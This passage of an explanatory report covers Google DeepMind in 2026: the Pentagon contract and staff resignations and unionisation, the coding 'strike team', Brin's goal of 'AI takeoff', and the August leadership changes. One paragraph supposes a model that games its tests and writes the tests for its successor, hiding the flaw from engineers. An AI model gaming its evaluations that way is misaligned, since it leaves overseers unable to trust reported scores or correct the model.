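OpenAI's February deal also allows all lawful uses, but OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google agreed to adjust its own on request. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract also seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, which Google's lacked. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" based on the available evidence.

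That evidence is lopsided because OpenAI chose which parts of its contract to publish, while the quotations from Google's contract came from a leak. Bullock cautioned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantees. The full contracts might differ less or more than the available excerpts do. OpenAI's deal was also unpopular with its own staff, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

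Anthropic insisted on contractual prohibitions and officially lost its place as a supplier. Axios reported that week that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models while the lawsuit continued. So the military couldn't easily do without a company that had refused its terms, which suggests that Google might also have had some bargaining power. But Google had many more government contracts to lose.

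### The contract and the protest since April

*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements covering its secret networks with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Oracle later became the eighth. Google's contract remains in place, and no change to its terms has become public.

A series of resignations followed the protest. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, Google's phone software, announced in June that he was leaving and said that "Google management has lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Turner published his essay in July. Dean left in August, but a later edit to *Why I left Google DeepMind* acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the contract.

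Two more researchers left Google DeepMind in October. One was Andreas Kirsch, who had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that he told the BBC Google's oversight was too weak for the company to deploy AI safely in classified settings. Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process.

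The other was Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had stopped work the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she also objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she was barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life. By November she had helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

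On 5 May, Google DeepMind staff in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, and called for an end to US and Israeli military use of Google's AI, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). The company declined but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

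Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 employees in London. They want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology that lets an army automate killing. Google says the unions have asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, so even if the organisers win the vote, they will probably have to negotiate separately for any say over military work.

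## April to December 2026: coding models, self-improving AI and the move to The Wall Street Journal

Between her two Pentagon stories in April 2026, Woo reported exclusively in The Information that Google DeepMind had formed a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to catch up with Anthropic's coding tools, which DeepMind's researchers thought were better than Gemini. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had the larger aim of reaching "AI takeoff", the point at which AI can improve itself, and saw better coding as a step towards it.

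### The strike team

Sebastian Borgeaud, a research engineer who had previously run pretraining at Google DeepMind, led the team. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text and code. Choosing him suggests that Google wanted to change how it trained its models and didn't think better software around the existing ones would be enough.

According to McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, three sources told The Information that Borgeaud was in charge, but only one said that Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, were directly involved. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) mentioned the three sources and then listed Brin and Kavukcuoglu as contributors, so readers could easily have thought all three sources had named them.

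The team concentrated on long coding tasks, such as writing a complete program from scratch. These require a model to read many files, work out what the user wants and carry out a long series of steps, over which small errors add up. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete the whole task correctly only about 36% of the time. With 99.5% accuracy on each step, it would do so about 78% of the time. A model that seems only slightly better on short problems can therefore be far more useful as an agent.

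Google also pushed its staff to use AI more. Android Authority relayed that the company tracked how much employees used its internal coding tool, Jetski, held mandatory training sessions and required AI for certain tasks. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* adds that Google had an internal leaderboard and that Brin wanted to require staff to use agents for multi-step work.

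A Google spokesperson told The Information that the company was seeing "tremendous adoption" of the tools, but Google was requiring people to use them, so adoption is weak evidence that they worked well. A leaderboard is also weak evidence, because an employee can climb it by giving an agent trivial jobs. Many programmers are still wary of these tools. heise cites a survey of 49,000 people by Stack Overflow, a website for developers, in which 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted their accuracy.

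### Models that stay inside Google

Google had mostly built its coding models for customers, but it now put more effort into models for its own engineers, trained on the company's private code. Like other large companies, Google has its own software libraries and conventions, which a model can learn from that code but could not reliably infer from public code alone.

Google can't release such a model because it contains trade secrets, as heise explains. Language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. Suppose Google trained a model on the code that ranks its search results and then sold access to the model. A customer who asked for help building a search engine might receive part of Google's method, and a competitor could send thousands of requests designed to extract the rest.

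According to McNamee, these models could still help Google improve the ones it releases. Most obviously, engineers could use the private models to write the software that trains the next public version of Gemini.

Android Authority suggested that Google might save its best models for internal use, but the reporting supports a narrower claim, that a model trained on Google's code should be better at working on that code. Such a model may be no better than the public Gemini at anything else. Private models still create a problem for outside safety researchers, who mostly test released models. They could not examine a model used only inside Google, even if it had written much of the software behind a public one.

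### How much code AI was writing

The Information's report compared two figures from before the strike team existed. In January, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was written using AI. In February, Anat Ashkenazi, Google's chief financial officer, said on an earnings call that coding agents wrote about 50% of Google's code.

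The gap is large, but the two companies may not have been counting the same thing. If an engineer rewrites half of an agent's draft, one company could count all of the result as AI-written, while another could count only the lines left unchanged. "Written using AI" is also looser than "written by coding agents". Cherny's figure is good advertising for the product he runs, and Ashkenazi was speaking to investors who wanted to hear that Google was making good use of AI.

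Neither figure measures how much of the thinking AI did. An engineer who decides what a program should do, describes it in detail and checks the result may type none of the code. So Anthropic's 100% doesn't mean that its models were doing most of its research.

### Brin's goal of AI takeoff

AI researchers write a lot of software to prepare training data, run experiments and score the results. On the path to takeoff, a model first does much of this programming, so the same number of researchers can run more experiments and find better ways to train models. They use what they learn to build a new model that programs better and can do more of the research, including harder parts such as choosing which experiments to run. Takeoff comes when the models can keep producing better successors without human help.

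Faster programming wouldn't be enough to get there. In a ten-week research project, for example, researchers might spend five weeks programming and five waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next. If AI made the programming ten times faster, the project would still take five and a half weeks, so the researchers would be working less than twice as fast. To speed up much more, Google would need AI that makes good research decisions, as well as more computing power or experiments that use less of it. But it was short of computing power. In *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters exclusive from August, Cai (2026) described tension between Google DeepMind and the company's cloud division over a limited supply of AI chips.

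Some retellings of the April story overstated how close the strike team's work was to takeoff. In the memo that The Information obtained, Brin wrote that to win "the final sprint" Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and "turn our models into primary developers". By agentic execution he presumably meant a model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself. A primary developer writes most of the software, but people can still decide what the software is for. Brin was describing programming, and an AI that runs its own research would have to do much more.

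The larger goal, takeoff, also comes from The Information's report. heise describes it as a long-term goal and better coding as an intermediate step towards it. Longport's *Anthropic Closes In* likewise attributes the idea to Brin, and defines takeoff as a stage at which AI improves itself and drives research autonomously. But Mishra (2026), in *Google assembling 'coding strike team' to rival Anthropic*, presents takeoff as the purpose of the strike team, which would turn coding models into "full AI researchers" and automate all of research and development. Brin may well want that eventually, but in April the team was trying to get models to finish long programming jobs.

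Some later evidence suggests that Brin was serious. A source told Cai that Brin had used his influence as co-founder to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human intervention. This is one person's account, and it could be the same person who spoke to The Information, but it describes Brin moving resources, which is stronger evidence than an ambitious memo.

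People concerned with AI safety pay attention to this goal because it would remove humans from a process in which they now catch mistakes. If a model that has learned to get high scores by exploiting weaknesses in its tests also writes the tests for its successor, the successor could learn to do the same, and the engineers might see only that the scores were improving. Research could also move so fast that nobody has time to understand one model before the next replaces it. Brin's memo shows that one of the most powerful people at Google was telling staff to hurry, though not that the company was close to any of this. The reporting on his longer-term aim gives safety researchers a reason to ask what checks Google would keep as its models take over more of the work.

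### The team's reorganisation

By early July, Google had already widened the strike team's work and given a formal structure to what had begun as a short-term group, Woo reported in a second exclusive for The Information, *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team Amid Struggle to Catch Up With Anthropic*. She was the only reporter credited. She cited "people familiar with the changes", so she had more than one source, but it is unclear whether any of them worked on the team.

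The team was now supposed to change how Google trained its models so that they would improve both at coding and at other work, such as making presentations. Coding and making presentations require much the same ability to work through files and keep track of a long task. To make a good presentation, an agent might have to read several reports, take figures from a spreadsheet, build the slides and check them for errors.

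But slides do little for AI research. Google wanted to catch up in what Woo called "the most lucrative AI applications", and Anthropic and OpenAI were extending their coding tools to other kinds of office work. Her second story makes the strike team look more like an ordinary commercial project than the first did. The commercial and research purposes are compatible, since a model that can finish long tasks is useful both to paying customers and to Google's researchers. Making the group permanent suggests that Google no longer expected to close the gap quickly.

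Google was losing prominent researchers to the same competitors. Noam Shazeer had gone to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Jumper's departure shows that Anthropic could attract some of Google's best-known scientists, but it doesn't explain why Google was behind in coding, since he was known for his work in biology.

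### The changes of 5 August

Google announced a much larger reorganisation on Wednesday 5 August in a message titled *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis gave up his title as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president, though Nolan noted that he didn't get the title of chief executive. Alphabet's shares fell by 4% or 5% that day.

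Woo mainly covered OpenAI that summer, and Cai published a detailed account of what had led to the changes, based on interviews with seven people. Readers can use it to check what Woo's earlier stories had implied about who held power at Google.

The April exclusive had linked Brin and Kavukcuoglu, as well as Borgeaud, to the strike team. Cai's sources describe Brin and Kavukcuoglu as the people pushing Gemini forward. Five of the sources said Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year before his promotion. Four said some other leaders at Google DeepMind had lost influence after Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect in 2025, with the job of putting Gemini into the company's products. Two said Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. On this evidence, the August announcement, which looked sudden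 from outside, mostly gave Kavukcuoglu formal authority over work he was already running.

This also shows a limit of The Information's March 2025 organisation chart, which put the whole laboratory under Hassabis. The chart was formally correct, but if Cai's sources are right, Hassabis had by then stopped managing the laboratory's most important product day to day.

Brin's part is harder to establish because he has no executive title, so no announcement or chart records what he does. In early 2025, Woo wrote in The Information about his call for Google's staff to work harder and come to the office every day. Two people told Cai that in recent months he had urged key staff to go all in on Gemini, and one of them said that he had told hundreds of employees at a meeting in April that the laboratory needed to move faster. He was very likely putting pressure on staff, but only one source says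 that he backed Kavukcuoglu, and there is no good evidence that he chose the new head of the laboratory.

In 2025 Woo reported that Google DeepMind had disbanded its "product impact unit", which worked to get the laboratory's research into Google's products, as part of an attempt to simplify how it made them. The change was minor on its own, but it was an early sign of where the laboratory was going. Kavukcuoglu's appointment as chief AI architect, and then as head of the laboratory, put product work much closer to the centre of its work.

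Jeff Dean announced his departure on the same day, after 27 years at the company. Nothing in Woo's stories on the strike team had suggested he would leave. He left to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who had all worked at Google. Nolan reports that the new company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. This is close to Brin's goal for the coding models, so Dean doesn't seem to have left because he objected to it. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Dean told The New York Times that a team outside a public company has more freedom to make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest.

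On 6 August Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that their daily work would stay the same but that several nontechnical teams would move out of Google DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure. Later that month DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people was moving to the group that handles lobbying and public policy. According to the article, some employees worried that the team might become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

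### The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google's models were still behind when Kavukcuoglu took over. The company delayed the planned June release of its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, by two months after internal tests showed that it trailed competitors in areas such as coding, according to Cai. 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026) relayed an explanation from unnamed sources, who blamed slow internal procedures and said that a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's leaders had left coding without enough resources.

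If that is right, Google's problem was partly management, and a strike team backed by a co-founder was a sensible response. The delay doesn't show that the team had failed, because Google had probably made many of the decisions behind Gemini 3.5 Pro before Borgeaud's group started work. The group had existed for only about four months, and a flagship model takes a long time to train.

According to Cai, Pichai and other executives said Google was at the frontier in some areas, such as video generation, and was committed to catching up in the others. In his note to staff on 5 August, Hassabis pointed to Gemini 4, which Google had not yet released, as a sign of progress.

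Woo moved to The Wall Street Journal later that month, and Google is once again her beat.
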